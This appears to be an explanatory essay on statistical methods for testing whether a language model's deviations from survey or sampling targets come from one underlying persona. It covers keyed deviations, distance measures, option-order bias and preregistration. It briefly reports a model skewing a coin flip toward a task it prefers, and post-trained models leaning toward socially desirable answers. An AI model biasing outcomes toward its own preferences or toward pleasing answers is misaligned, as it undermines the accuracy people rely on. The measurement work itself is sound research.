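# Testing whether a language model's deviations from target distributions come from one underlying persona

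## The question and the two predictions

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by estimating which words are likely to come next. Researchers increasingly use these models as stand-ins for people, for example by asking a model to answer a survey as residents of a certain country would. The model's answers often differ from those people give. Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025), in *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, report a gap in values between OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT and the average American. *Random Silicon Sampling* (2024) describes a trial of ten survey questions on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, in which the simulated answers matched the human ones only on income inequality. The paper suggests that a trained lean towards harmlessness may explain the lopsided answers on several of the questions. Checking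 a guess like this about a common source requires a particular kind of test.

Suppose a researcher asks a model to reproduce how a country's adults answered a survey question about whether the state should raise taxes on high incomes. In the survey, 50% said yes, but over many runs, 65% of the model's answers are yes. The extra 15 points might come from a persona, meaning a stable set of traits and preferences that would shape the model's outputs in many contexts. In that case, the model should also lean left on immigration, and it should still lean left on taxes when the researcher asks in Spanish or lists "no" before "yes". If the extra points come from a quirk of that one question instead, there is no reason to expect the lean anywhere else.

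### How a model arrives at an answer

Given a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks), a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the model's function in terms it admits are crude: the model predicts which tokens are likely to come next if the text comes from the same distribution as the public text of the internet. For a survey question with the options "yes" and "no", an experimenter can read the two probabilities directly or run the model many times and count the answers.

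Developers train a model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, they adjust it to give more probability to the token that comes next in an enormous text corpus, which produces a base model. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes the objective of this training. If p̂(u | c) is the frequency with which the continuation u follows the text c in the corpus, and p(u | c) is the model's probability for the same continuation, training minimises the average of −log p(u | c). This is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p̂ and p, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the two distributions are identical. With enough data and perfect training, a base model would reproduce its corpus, including minority views. It would match a surveyed population only if the corpus did, so Kang and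 colleagues have to assume that the corpus matches the population.

In post-training, developers give the base model dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust it towards the replies they prefer, such as helpful and accurate ones. The resulting post-trained model, the kind behind ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, has learned to produce the replies of the Assistant character. Developers do not usually train it to match the frequencies of a population.

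The target distribution is the set of probabilities that a model's outputs should match. It can come from a survey, as with the 50% above, or from the task itself, as with a fair coin. The deviation is the difference between the model's output distribution and the target. A context is one combination of topic, framing, language and prompt format in which an experimenter measures the deviation. To compare deviations across topics, the experimenter needs a rule, fixed in advance, that gives each one a sign. For example, the rule might count extra support for either redistribution or immigration as positive, so that a positive sign always means a lean to the left. Deviations signed this way are called keyed deviations.

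### A predictor with no leaning of its own

According to the pure-predictor account, a model estimates which text is likely to come next and has no leaning of its own. Any opinions in its outputs are those of the text's likely author.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, built a toy version. He imagined an encyclopedia in which each article has a single author, drawn from one of three equal groups. A-type authors believe a set of propositions A, B-type authors believe a different set B, and credulous authors believe everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles, each ten propositions long and with no label for its author, and trained a small network on them. Of the articles the network then produced, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type author and 36% only a credulous author, which is close to the mix in the training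 data. Halfway through an article, a simple linear readout of the network's internal state identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that state to the average for A-type articles, the network generated A-type propositions 89% of the time. The network clearly held a good deal of information about who believes what, but Andreas argues that we should not expect the network as a whole to hold a belief about any of the propositions.

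In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus drew a similar distinction between the simulator, meaning the trained network, and the simulacra, the characters that appear in its text. Janus compared the simulator to the laws of physics, which govern both rocks and people with plans but have no plans themselves. Similarly, a network that can continue a villain's speech can also continue his opponent's, or describe an accident that ruins him because the plot requires one.

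Shanahan and his co-authors used the game of twenty questions to argue that a chatbot doesn't commit to one answer in advance. A player asks the chatbot to think of an object, questions it, gives up and asks for the answer, then regenerates that answer. Sometimes the chatbot names a different object that fits all the earlier replies just as well, which could not happen if it had settled on an object at the start. They think that the text so far likewise narrows the range of possible characters without committing the model to any one of them, and that there is no authentic voice underneath. However, they were writing about the base model, so the claim needs separate support for a model that has been through post-training.

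If the pure-predictor account is right, a model that misstates a population's views on taxes has made a bad estimate. The error has causes specific to that question, perhaps sparse text on the subject or ambiguous wording, and an error on a question about immigration has different causes.

### One favoured character

According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), the simulators picture treated characters as temporary products of role-play, but more recent writers hold that post-training shapes one helpful persona and that a model by default works by predicting what this persona would do. The interpretability paper *The Assistant Axis* (2026) likewise reports that models can represent many personas but typically default to an Assistant identity that comes from post-training.

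Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) named the idea in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post on Anthropic's alignment blog. They do not claim that its ingredients are original, and they cite Andreas, janus and Shanahan among their predecessors. In their version, pre-training teaches a model a distribution over personas drawn from the corpus: real people, fictional characters, and both real and fictional AI systems. That distribution already contains many hypotheses about what an assistant in a dialogue might be like, including rude and manipulative ones. Each post-training example then serves as evidence. When developers train the model to give output y to input x, hypotheses under which the Assistant would say y gain weight and the rest lose it. This produces a narrower distribution over Assistant personas, whose traits largely determine how the finished product behaves. On this view, a base model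 has many personas that the preceding text selects among, while post-training leaves the model favouring one persona or a cluster of similar ones.

The persona account is appealing partly because it explains some odd results. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it went on to state that the United States has 38 states. The two topics are unrelated, but a person writing in the nineteenth century would give outdated answers on both. The pattern is suggestive, but the explanation came after the result, and it is fairly easy to think of a character who fits a known finding. A test of the persona account has to specify the direction of the deviations it predicts beforehand.

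Kang and colleagues put the contrast between base and post-trained models into a formula. They treat a human reply u to a text c as a mixture over the hidden state z of the speaker, which covers personality, mood, beliefs and goals:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

In a base model, the text c affects which speakers are likely, through the term p(z | c). They argue that after instruction tuning, the personality part of z hardly depends on c any more. Under this strong form of the persona hypothesis, the same personality enters the integral even when the topic, the language or the order of the options changes.

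Marks and colleagues claim less. They say the Assistant need not be a single coherent persona, consistent across contexts, because text in the prompt still shifts the distribution. They also leave open how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant accounts for. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *The persona selection model*, adds that models may become less persona-like as post-training gets longer and more intensive.

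The pure-predictor and persona accounts do not strictly exclude each other. On what Marks and colleagues call the operating system view, a post-trained network is still a neutral engine with no goals, and the Assistant is a character running inside it that accounts for most of what the network predicts. For a test against a target distribution, it matters whether the Assistant's traits get into answers that should be someone else's. Marks and colleagues give the example of an actor playing Hamlet who has the prince call for higher pay for actors. Their actor stands for a hidden persona that plays the Assistant, but in a simulated survey the Assistant is the actor, playing a thousand respondents. If its own traits affected the answers, they would push every respondent the same way, whereas a faithful portrayal would leave no trace of the Assistant in the totals.

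### What each account predicts

Write s(c) for the keyed deviation in context c, and split it into two parts:

s(c) = λ(c) · m + e(c)

Here m is the model's overall lean on the trait. The factor λ(c) is how much the context lets the trait show, and it is never negative because the key already defines which direction counts as positive. The remainder e(c) is the part specific to the context.

If the deviations come from one persona, m differs from zero. Apart from noise, the keyed deviations then have the same sign on taxes and immigration, in English and Spanish, and with the options in either order. Their average converges to a nonzero value as the number of contexts grows. The sign in one context also helps predict the sign in an untested context.

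Under idiosyncratic error, m is zero and the remainders are uncorrelated and favour neither side. Positive and negative deviations therefore cancel, and the average over n contexts shrinks towards zero roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Knowing that a model leaned left on taxes doesn't help predict its lean on immigration. The English and Spanish versions of one tax question may well share an error specific to that question, so agreement between them is weaker evidence of a single persona than agreement between taxes and immigration.

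Both predictions depend on the scoring key. A libertarian persona would favour open borders, a left-wing position, and low taxes, a right-wing one, so a left–right key would score it as noise. Failing to find a shared direction is therefore evidence only against a persona with the trait the experimenter named, in contexts where that trait could show. It does not refute the persona selection model, under which different prompts can bring out different personas.

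A positive result is also hard to interpret, because a shared direction can have a cause other than a persona. If two-thirds of the authors in Andreas's encyclopedia had been A-types, a network trained on it would lean towards A on every subject just by reproducing the corpus. Real corpora also over-represent some groups and views. Response habits can produce a shared direction too. If "yes" happens to be the left-wing answer to every question in a survey, a model that says yes too often will look left-wing throughout. A model that exaggerates majorities will also look left-wing if most of the majorities lean left. In each case the keyed deviations have the same sign, and the bare test favours a persona that may not exist. Marks and colleagues report one result that a skewed corpus is unlikely to explain, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, unlike its base model, gave more probability to the coin-flip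 outcome that led to a task it prefers.

### Why size cannot decide the matter

Studies of simulated surveys often report how far a model's answers are from human answers. A common measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions and runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). In the tax example it is (0.15 + 0.15)/2 = 0.15. Taking absolute values removes the direction of each deviation, and the two predictions differ only in direction. The table gives invented keyed deviations for two models.

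| Context | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes, English | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Immigration, English | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| Taxes, Spanish | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| Taxes, English, options reversed | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Average keyed deviation | +0.15 | 0 |
| Average total variation distance | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The two models are equally far from their target distributions. Only Model A shows the pattern a persona would produce, and four contexts are too few to establish even that, because if the signs were independent coin tosses, all four would agree one time in eight. Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?*, found something like Model B, with strong bias on each topic that varied at random from one topic to the next. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) urges caution in treating a model's answers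 as equivalent to a population's. Large distances justify that caution, but they don't justify inferring a persona.

Random sampling also produces some distance, even when a model matches its target exactly. With a 50–50 target and 100 sampled answers, the average distance would be about 0.04, because random samples rarely split evenly. Keyed deviations from the same samples would fall on both sides of zero and cancel out.

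Small deviations can therefore be more informative than large ones. If a model errs by 20 percentage points on each of 200 survey questions, in independent random directions, its average keyed deviation will typically be within 1.5 points of zero. A second model that leans 2 points to the left on every question is only a tenth as far from the target distributions, but its deviations are the ones that call for a common explanation.

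## Choosing a target and measuring a signed deviation

A difference between a model's answers and a target distribution is an error only if there was some reason for the model to match it. Stated probabilities, survey results and frequencies in text can all serve as targets, but each suits only some models and prompts.

### What the model should match

Sometimes the target follows from the prompt. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024), the numbers in a text imply, for example, a 98 in 197 chance that the next word is "red" and a 99 in 197 chance that it is "blue". In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) give the model a distribution, such as 70% A and 30% B, and ask for one draw. A target like this suits a post-trained model, because developers train it to follow instructions.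 It suits a base model only if text like the prompt actually continues with those frequencies. People who write stories about coin flips may well choose heads more than half the time, and a base model that does the same has predicted their text correctly. Heads and tails also have no political meaning, so a coin flip can reveal a lean only when the experimenter attaches something to the outcome, as in the flip that decided which task Claude would get.

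A survey is the right target when the prompt says whose answers the model should produce. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) had three post-trained models answer as 5,441 invented respondents, each described by eight attributes such as age, party and church attendance. The ten questions came from the American National Election Studies, a long-running political survey, and the paper compares the models' totals with those of the real respondents. It does not apply the weights that adjust the sample to the adult population, so its target is the people who took the survey, not Americans in general. Even a weighted survey estimates its population with some sampling error.

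If the prompt doesn't name a population, a comparison between a model's answers and a target distribution is much harder to interpret. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which 43 models, many of them base models, answered 25 questions from the US census bureau's American Community Survey. The prompt contained only the question, lettered options and the word "Answer:", as on a test, and did not mention the United States or a randomly chosen adult. One item asks whether the person has given birth in the past 12 months, and most Americans answer no. But a base model has to predict what follows the question in any text where it might appear, including a form that one new mother filled in or an exercise in a textbook, so its probabilities can differ from the census even if it predicts correctly. The models' answers depended mostly on the order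 and labels of the options, which makes them hard to interpret as a view about Americans. Naming the population in the prompt helps, though a base model's answers will still be only as representative as its corpus.

When a question doesn't name a population, a post-trained model answers as the Assistant. The gap between its answer and a national survey measures how far the Assistant's opinions are from the nation's, but the prompt didn't ask the model to reproduce the nation's opinions. The gap is still useful because it shows which way the Assistant leans, which we can use to predict the direction of the model's deviations when a prompt does name a population.

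For a base model, the most defensible target is the frequency of continuations in held-out text, which comes from the same sources as the training corpus but was kept out of training. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why a base model should match these frequencies closely. Suppose that on some set of questions a model gives its favourite answer a probability of 70%, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the favourite's probability on all those questions would reduce the training loss, and pre-training should already have made such an easy improvement. The argument holds only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up with each answer. To test the argument, they grouped replies with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. Base models that answered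 directly were reliably well calibrated on four datasets, but instruction tuning with reinforcement learning made models poorly calibrated.

Calibration of this kind is weaker than a match on every prompt, because overestimates and underestimates within the 70% group can cancel. The questions were also factual, so to apply the idea to opinions, an experimenter could take 1,000 held-out forum posts and cut each one off just before the writer takes a side on taxes. If 620 writers went on to support higher taxes, and the model's average probability for support was 0.70, the deviation would be 8 percentage points towards support. The experimenter has to average over many posts because each has only one real continuation. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) avoids this problem by using an artificial language generated by GPT2-medium, an older model that gives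 every sequence a known probability.

Held-out text also suits the persona test because the target leans left if the corpus does, so a base model that faithfully reproduces its corpus shows no deviation. However, few developers release their corpora, and held-out text is a poor target for post-trained models, which have learned to write the Assistant's replies.

### Three ways to obtain the model's distribution

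An experimenter can read the probabilities of the answer tokens directly. For two options labelled A and B, the experimenter takes the model's next-token probabilities for "A" and "B" and divides each by their sum. Each answer has several spellings, so *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* adds up the probabilities of "red", "Red" and the versions of both with a leading space. This method is exact and takes little compute, and it suits base models because they are trained directly on next-token probabilities. It requires access to those probabilities, which commercial providers often restrict.

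A post-trained model's first token may be a poor predictor of its final answer. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the most likely answer letter at the first position with the option the model chose in its written reply. On 414 opinion questions, the two differed up to 66.2% of the time for Meta's smallest Llama 2 chat model, and 13.3% for the largest. Some replies opened with a word such as "Sure", and others turned into refusals. When the prompt included a sample question with the sample answer "C", the largest model's most likely first letter was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when the prompt only told it to start with a letter. Written answers were more evenly spread, and *Look at the Text* (2024) also found them more robust to changes in the prompt.

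Those models are old, but a recent result on mathematics problems suggests that the issue remains. According to *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma4-31B gave its most likely first token a probability of 0.995. Forcing it to start with a less likely token hardly changed how often it solved the problem. A first-token probability near 1 can therefore reflect a fixed way of starting a response and be a poor guide to the answer. The base version spread its probability more evenly across first tokens, and its success rate fell from 70% with the most likely token to 55% with the twentieth most likely.

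Repeated sampling avoids this by letting the model finish its reply and recording which option it chose, but it needs many runs. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, drew five answers per question, so each estimated share could move only in steps of 20 percentage points. The experimenter also has to choose a temperature, which sharpens the distribution below 1 and flattens it above 1. At 0.7, which that study used, a 60/40 split between two options becomes 64/36. If the target for the first option were 62%, the model would appear 2 points too low at temperature 1 and 2 points too high at 0.7. Measuring the model's own probabilities therefore requires temperature 1, while measuring a product's behavior requires the product's settings.

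An experimenter should also decide beforehand whether to drop questions the model refuses or count refusal as an answer, and should report the refusal rate. Wang and colleagues found that the smallest Llama 2 chat model refused about half of the opinion questions, and the ones it did answer are unlikely to be a random sample.

The third method is to ask the model to describe the distribution, for example by listing the percentage of Democrats who would choose each option. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) compared all these methods in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. Their benchmark covers American opinion polls, cross-national surveys and a new dataset in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read particular books. They told the model which group to imitate, and in some tests also gave it that group's answers to five similar questions. They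 scored each model by the total variation distance (TV) between its distribution and that of the group's real answers, averaged over questions and groups.

OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 0.229 when it described the distribution, 0.278 when it wrote out a sequence of 30 simulated answers, and 0.550 when the researchers read its token probabilities (lower is better). Giving every option the same probability would have scored 0.363. The sequence method is at a disadvantage because even 30 perfect draws would score 0.115 on average. So GPT-4 did much better or much worse than an uninformed guess, depending on how the researchers obtained its answers. Kambhatla and colleagues later found that most of the larger models they tested, though not a small one, also did better when describing a distribution than when sampled repeatedly. Jang and colleagues found that models can describe distributions they cannot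 sample from.

An experimenter who wants to make a claim about simulated people should sample written answers and use described distributions as a check, even if another method scores better. Repeated sampling shows how the model answers when it plays members of a group, which is where an underlying persona's traits might affect the answers, while a description gives only the model's estimate for the group. If the description is accurate but the simulated members all lean left, a wrong estimate cannot explain the lean. Exaggeration of the majority view still could, so the comparison is informative mainly on items where the majority leans right. If the description also leans left, the lean may come from a wrong estimate of the population.

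### What a distance leaves out

Meister and colleagues' benchmark ranks models by distance. TV works well for this, but it discards direction. Jensen–Shannon divergence also discards direction. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the model's distribution and the target each are from their average, so swapping the two doesn't change the result. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is not symmetric, but it is never negative, and with a 50–50 target it gives the same value for 65% yes as for 35% yes.

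Some measures account for the order of the answers. The Wasserstein distance multiplies the probability that has to move by the number of steps it moves, so changing "strongly agree" to "agree" adds less distance than changing it to "strongly disagree". But a shift of the same size adds the same distance in either direction. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, found that Qwen3-4B, a Chinese model, had a normalised distance of 0.436 from Chinese survey answers, the worst match between any model and country in their study. This distance alone doesn't show whether the simulated Chinese respondents were too traditional or not traditional enough. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) includes one signed measure, the difference in standard deviation, but its sign shows only whether the model's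 answers are too uniform or too varied.

When Meister and colleagues told models to answer as Democrats, the simulated readers were "very unlikely" to read a given book 13% of the time, compared with 33% for real Democrats, and "very likely" 25% of the time, compared with 12%. Both errors overstate interest in reading, but an average TV would not distinguish them from equally large errors that understate it.

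### The keyed deviation

To recover the direction, the experimenter gives each answer a a weight w(a) between 0 and 1 according to where it falls on the trait axis. On a left–right axis, the most left-wing answer might get 1, the most right-wing 0 and a middle answer 0.5. If q(a) is the model's probability for an answer and p(a) is the target's, the keyed deviation is the model's mean score minus the target's:

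D = Σ w(a) q(a) − Σ w(a) p(a)

It runs from −1 to 1. Here are two invented survey items with this key.

| | "Raise taxes on high incomes" | "Reduce immigration" |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for agree, neither, disagree | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| Survey answers | 40%, 20%, 40% | 50%, 20%, 30% |
| Model's answers | 55%, 20%, 25% | 65%, 20%, 15% |
| Total variation distance | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Survey mean | 0.50 | 0.40 |
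| Model mean | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Keyed deviation | +0.15 | −0.15 |

The model agrees with both items 15 percentage points more often than the target, so the total variation distance (TV) is the same for each. Agreement is the left-wing answer on taxes and the right-wing answer on immigration, so the keyed deviations have opposite signs and average zero. A habit of agreeing would produce this pattern, whereas a left-wing persona would give both keyed deviations the same sign.

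Measuring a signed deviation requires subtracting the target mean from the model's mean answer. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) codes answers to 46 American survey questions as +1 for conservative and −1 for liberal. Such codes place a model on the political spectrum, but they don't show whether it misrepresents the population it is simulating. If 70% of a population takes the left-wing side of a question and a model simulating it does so 60% of the time, the model's answers are mostly left-wing but deviate to the right of the population's.

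Chapala and colleagues use a nearly identical measure, the signed desirability gap, where positive values indicate a lean toward socially desirable answers. In their results, distance and signed gap rank the models differently. GPT-4.1-mini was closer to the human answers than Llama-3.1-70B, with an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.078 against 0.141, but its average signed gap was larger, at +0.187 against +0.117. Llama made large errors in both directions, which partly cancelled, while GPT-4.1-mini leaned more consistently toward socially desirable answers.

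With weights from 0 to 1, the keyed deviation cannot exceed the TV, but it can be far smaller. If a model moves 10% of its answers from the middle to one extreme and another 10% to the other, the TV is 0.20 but the keyed deviation is zero. Where the answers have no simple order, Chapala and colleagues give the desirable option a weight of 1 and the rest 0, so the keyed deviation misses any shift among the rest. The results should therefore include both measures.

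For two options there is also a version in log-odds. If q is the model's probability for the option at the positive end and p is the target's, then

L = ln(q / (1 − q)) − ln(p / (1 − p))

A move from 50% to 65% gives L = 0.62, and a move from 90% to 95% gives L = 0.75. The second move is only 5 points, but it halves the other option's share. Log-odds suit token probabilities because the difference between two answer tokens' log probabilities does not depend on how much probability goes to other tokens. They suit repeated sampling less well, because L is infinite if all 200 samples give the same answer, as can happen with post-trained models. Adding a fraction of a count to each option keeps L finite, but its value then depends mostly on the fraction.

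On a single item, D and L always have the same sign, but their averages over several items can have opposite signs. Suppose a model moves from 50% to 65% on one item and from 95% to 85% on another. The average of D is +0.025 and the average of L is −0.30, so the experimenter has to choose between them before looking at the data.

### Who sets the key

The simplest approach is to have coders read each question, without seeing any model output, and record which answers express more of the trait. Some questions have no direction, and the coders should be able to record that too. Chapala and colleagues excluded a question about the current state of the economy from their signed measure for this reason. At least two coders should work independently. Cohen's kappa is a common measure of their agreement that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. If two coders each mark "agree" as the left-wing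 answer on half of 50 items, they would be expected to agree on 25 by chance. If they actually agree on 45, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8. They can discuss or drop the other five, as long as they do so before the model runs.

Random mistakes in the key make a real lean look smaller. If 10% of the items have the wrong sign, a uniform lean appears to be 80% of its true size. Shared mistakes are worse, which is a good reason not to let the model under test set the key. Its own lean could affect which answers it labels as neutral or extreme.

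The key can also come from human data, for example by counting an answer as left-wing if people on the left choose it more often than people on the right. This replaces judgement with a rule, but ties the key to one country and period. Chapala and colleagues used this comparison to check their own labels, and found that the socially desirable answer was also more left-leaning on every item that had a direction. A positive average on those items therefore fits either a left-wing persona or one that is eager to please. Only items on which the two keys disagree could distinguish these personas, though items that barely divide left from right, such as the one on drug addiction, give a cleaner test of desirability.

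Researchers who use a statistical model still need a key to set the direction of each question. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate from models' answers which questions best distinguish liberal from conservative output, but each question's direction still comes from its coding. If researchers then kept only the questions that distinguish best and tested the same answers for a lean, they would be using the data twice.

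Choosing the axis after seeing the data can invalidate the test. Any set of deviations will look consistent if the experimenter can choose each item's sign, because the average keyed deviation then equals the average absolute deviation. For the Llama-3.1-70B results above, this would raise the average from 0.117 to 0.178 and leave no item with a negative keyed deviation. Trying several plausible axes has a similar effect. With 20 independent axes and a 5% false-positive rate for each, there is a 64% chance that at least one will falsely show a lean.

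The other choices in this section give a researcher more opportunities to find a favourable result. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) re-analysed a published simulation of survey respondents in 66 defensible ways, varying choices such as the model and its settings. The correlation between the human and simulated patterns of association ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. A researcher can limit this flexibility by registering the target, prompts, elicitation method, temperature, key and formula in advance. Jang and colleagues, for instance, selected their 100 opinion questions by a preregistered rule. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes registering the analysis before the next model exists, so that nobody can have already tried out an axis on it. Exploring old results is a reasonable way to find a candidate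 axis, as long as the test uses new questions.

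## Choosing contexts and removing response habits

A single keyed deviation has many possible causes. If a model simulating Americans leans left on a tax question, the reason could be a persona, a mistake about that question, a loaded phrase, a skew in English-language training text or a preference for the first option in a list. To separate these causes, the experimenter measures the deviation in many contexts, chosen so that a mistake, a loaded phrase or an option-order preference should produce the lean in only some of them. A skew in the training text can produce it in all of them.

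### What each factor can rule out

| Factor | Example of a change | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Taxes, immigration, policing | A mistake specific to one question or subject |
| Framing | An interview, a form, a newspaper's report of a poll | A reaction to particular wording |
| Language | English, Spanish, Japanese | A habit of one language's text |
| Format | Order and labels of the options | A preference for a position or a label |

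Each change of context must keep the target distribution the same. People's survey answers change with the wording of the question, so a paraphrase may have a different target. It is safer to quote the survey's question and vary the text around it. Similarly, a Spanish prompt should still name American adults, because a model asked only about "adults" may reasonably answer for a different country.

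Format changes can be simple. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) lists the answers to a question about the importance of religion from most to least important and then in reverse, and asks for either the number of an answer or its full text. *QSTN* (2025) describes software that automates reversals, shuffles and paraphrases. The format also has to work for every model in the comparison. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), base models gave invalid answers significantly more often than instruction-tuned models and tended to list several options instead of choosing one. Reading the probabilities of the answer tokens avoids this problem for base models.

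### A crossed design and its cost

In a crossed design, every item appears in every combination of framing, language and format. This matters because a lean may depend on a combination, such as Spanish with the left-wing option first. An experimenter who starts from an English baseline and changes one factor at a time would never test that combination.

A design with 12 topics, 10 items per topic, 3 framings, 3 languages and 4 formats has 36 versions of each of the 120 items, or 4,320 cells. Sampling 100 answers per cell takes 432,000 calls for one model and twice that for a base model and its post-trained version. Reading token probabilities instead takes one call per cell. For comparison, Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, made 150,000 requests per model to survey 100 invented shoppers about sneakers and boots.

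The easiest way to reduce the number of calls is to collect fewer repeated answers. Suppose a model's item errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With 120 items, the standard error of the average lean is then about 1.83 points at 100 answers per cell and 1.84 points at 10, so 10 answers per cell, or 43,200 calls in total, would give almost the same precision. The number of items limits precision, or the number of topics does if items on one topic share their errors.

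Adding paraphrases also usually helps more than adding repeats. Helm and Priebe split 100 calls per shopper on each product in two ways. Their test detected a preference in 16% of simulated surveys of an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model when they used 5 paraphrases with 20 repeats each, and in 67% when they used 20 paraphrases with 5 repeats each. A paraphrase often shifted many shoppers' answers in the same direction, and repeating it could not average out that shift.

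Prompt wording does not always matter this much. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that it hardly affected the average result of a safety benchmark, while the choice of grading model mattered a great deal. A design with three prompts and three graders cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the original cost. The full crossed design cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. Messing therefore recommends a small pilot to find which factors matter. For the persona test, the pilot should use items that the main experiment leaves out, so that nobody chooses contexts based on the lean they show.

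### Repeatable errors and a shared lean

Here are invented keyed deviations for four items in two formats.

| Item | First format | Second format |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | +0.10 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | −0.12 | −0.11 |
| Policing | +0.09 | +0.08 |
| Health care | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Average | 0 | 0 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.99, so the model repeats its errors almost perfectly, but the errors don't lean in a shared direction across questions. They fit the idiosyncratic account well, because an error can be specific to one question and still recur across runs.

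Two formats can also have the same average deviation but a negative correlation. If two items deviate by +0.04 and +0.06 in one format and by +0.06 and +0.04 in the other, the correlation is −1, but both averages are +0.05. A correlation ignores each format's average deviation, which would reflect a persona's lean. A high correlation between formats therefore shows that the measurement is repeatable, but researchers can easily mistake it for evidence of a persona.

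Real models do give repeatable answers without always taking the same side. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, had ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models rate two courses of action in each of 20 moral dilemmas, one that served the greater good and one that followed a moral rule. Huang varied the scale, its direction and the wording, and scored the preference from −1 for the rule to +1 for the greater good. Each model's scores spread across the whole range from dilemma to dilemma, but typically differed by only 0.10 to 0.21 between versions of the same dilemma. These ratings show that the models hold stable positions on dilemmas, but Huang did not compare them with a target, so they don't show whether deviations from one are stable.

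### Option position and option labels

If every question lists the left-wing answer first, a model that prefers first options will appear to lean left on all of them. The effect can be large. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, tended to choose later options, and reversing the response scale changed its average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

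The remedy depends on whether the answers have a natural order. If they don't, the experimenter can rotate them, from A B C D to D A B C and so on, until each answer has appeared once in each position. Rotation would scramble a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", so the experimenter instead reverses the whole scale in half of the runs. Reversal doesn't remove every preference for particular letters. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested this by adding known preferences to models' recorded outputs. Combining each order with its reverse cancelled a steady preference for earlier letters, but not a preference for the outer letters over the inner ones, because the outer options stay on the outside when the list is reversed.

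Labels need separate treatment because "A" normally comes first. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* separates the two with four versions of a question about sex:

- A. Male, B. Female
- A. Female, B. Male
- B. Male, A. Female
- B. Female, A. Male

These are the four formats in the design above. In that study, label preference was generally stronger than position preference, especially in small models. The researchers suspected that models favoured "A" because it often begins English sentences. When they replaced "B" with "I", which begins even more sentences, the small models favoured "I". Labels such as R, S and N reduced the label preference somewhat but increased the position preference, so counterbalancing is still necessary with labels that seem neutral.

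An experimenter also cannot measure position preference in one model and subtract it from another. *GYROval* (2026) describes the direction of the preference as disputed and specific to each model. In Huang's yes/no questions, the Gemini models favoured the first option, while the Claude models with a sizable position preference favoured the last. Changing the labels could reverse the same model's preference.

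The newest models seem less sensitive to option order on factual questions. Ok and colleagues asked three OpenAI models the same multiple-choice questions with the options in several orders, and repeated one order to see how often answers changed by chance. GPT-6.1 Sol changed its answer 1.6% of the time when the order changed and 1.7% when it didn't. For GPT-6 Luna the figures were 21.0% and 16.8%, so order had some effect. These results may not carry over to opinion questions, though. In the open models they tested, answers changed mostly where the two leading options had similar probabilities, and a model that accurately simulates a divided public will often give the leading options similar probabilities.

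Ok and colleagues also separate how often answers change from which position the changed answers move to. The second matters more for a persona test because changes that favour the first position can create a false lean, whereas changes that favour no position add noise.

The position of a "don't know" option should vary too. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that a model chose "unknown" 92.6% of the time when that option came first and about 95% of the time in the other two positions. Using one fixed order misstated the overall rate by only 0.21 percentage points, but 7.8% of items switched between an answer and "unknown" when the order changed.

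### Yes-saying and midpoint answers

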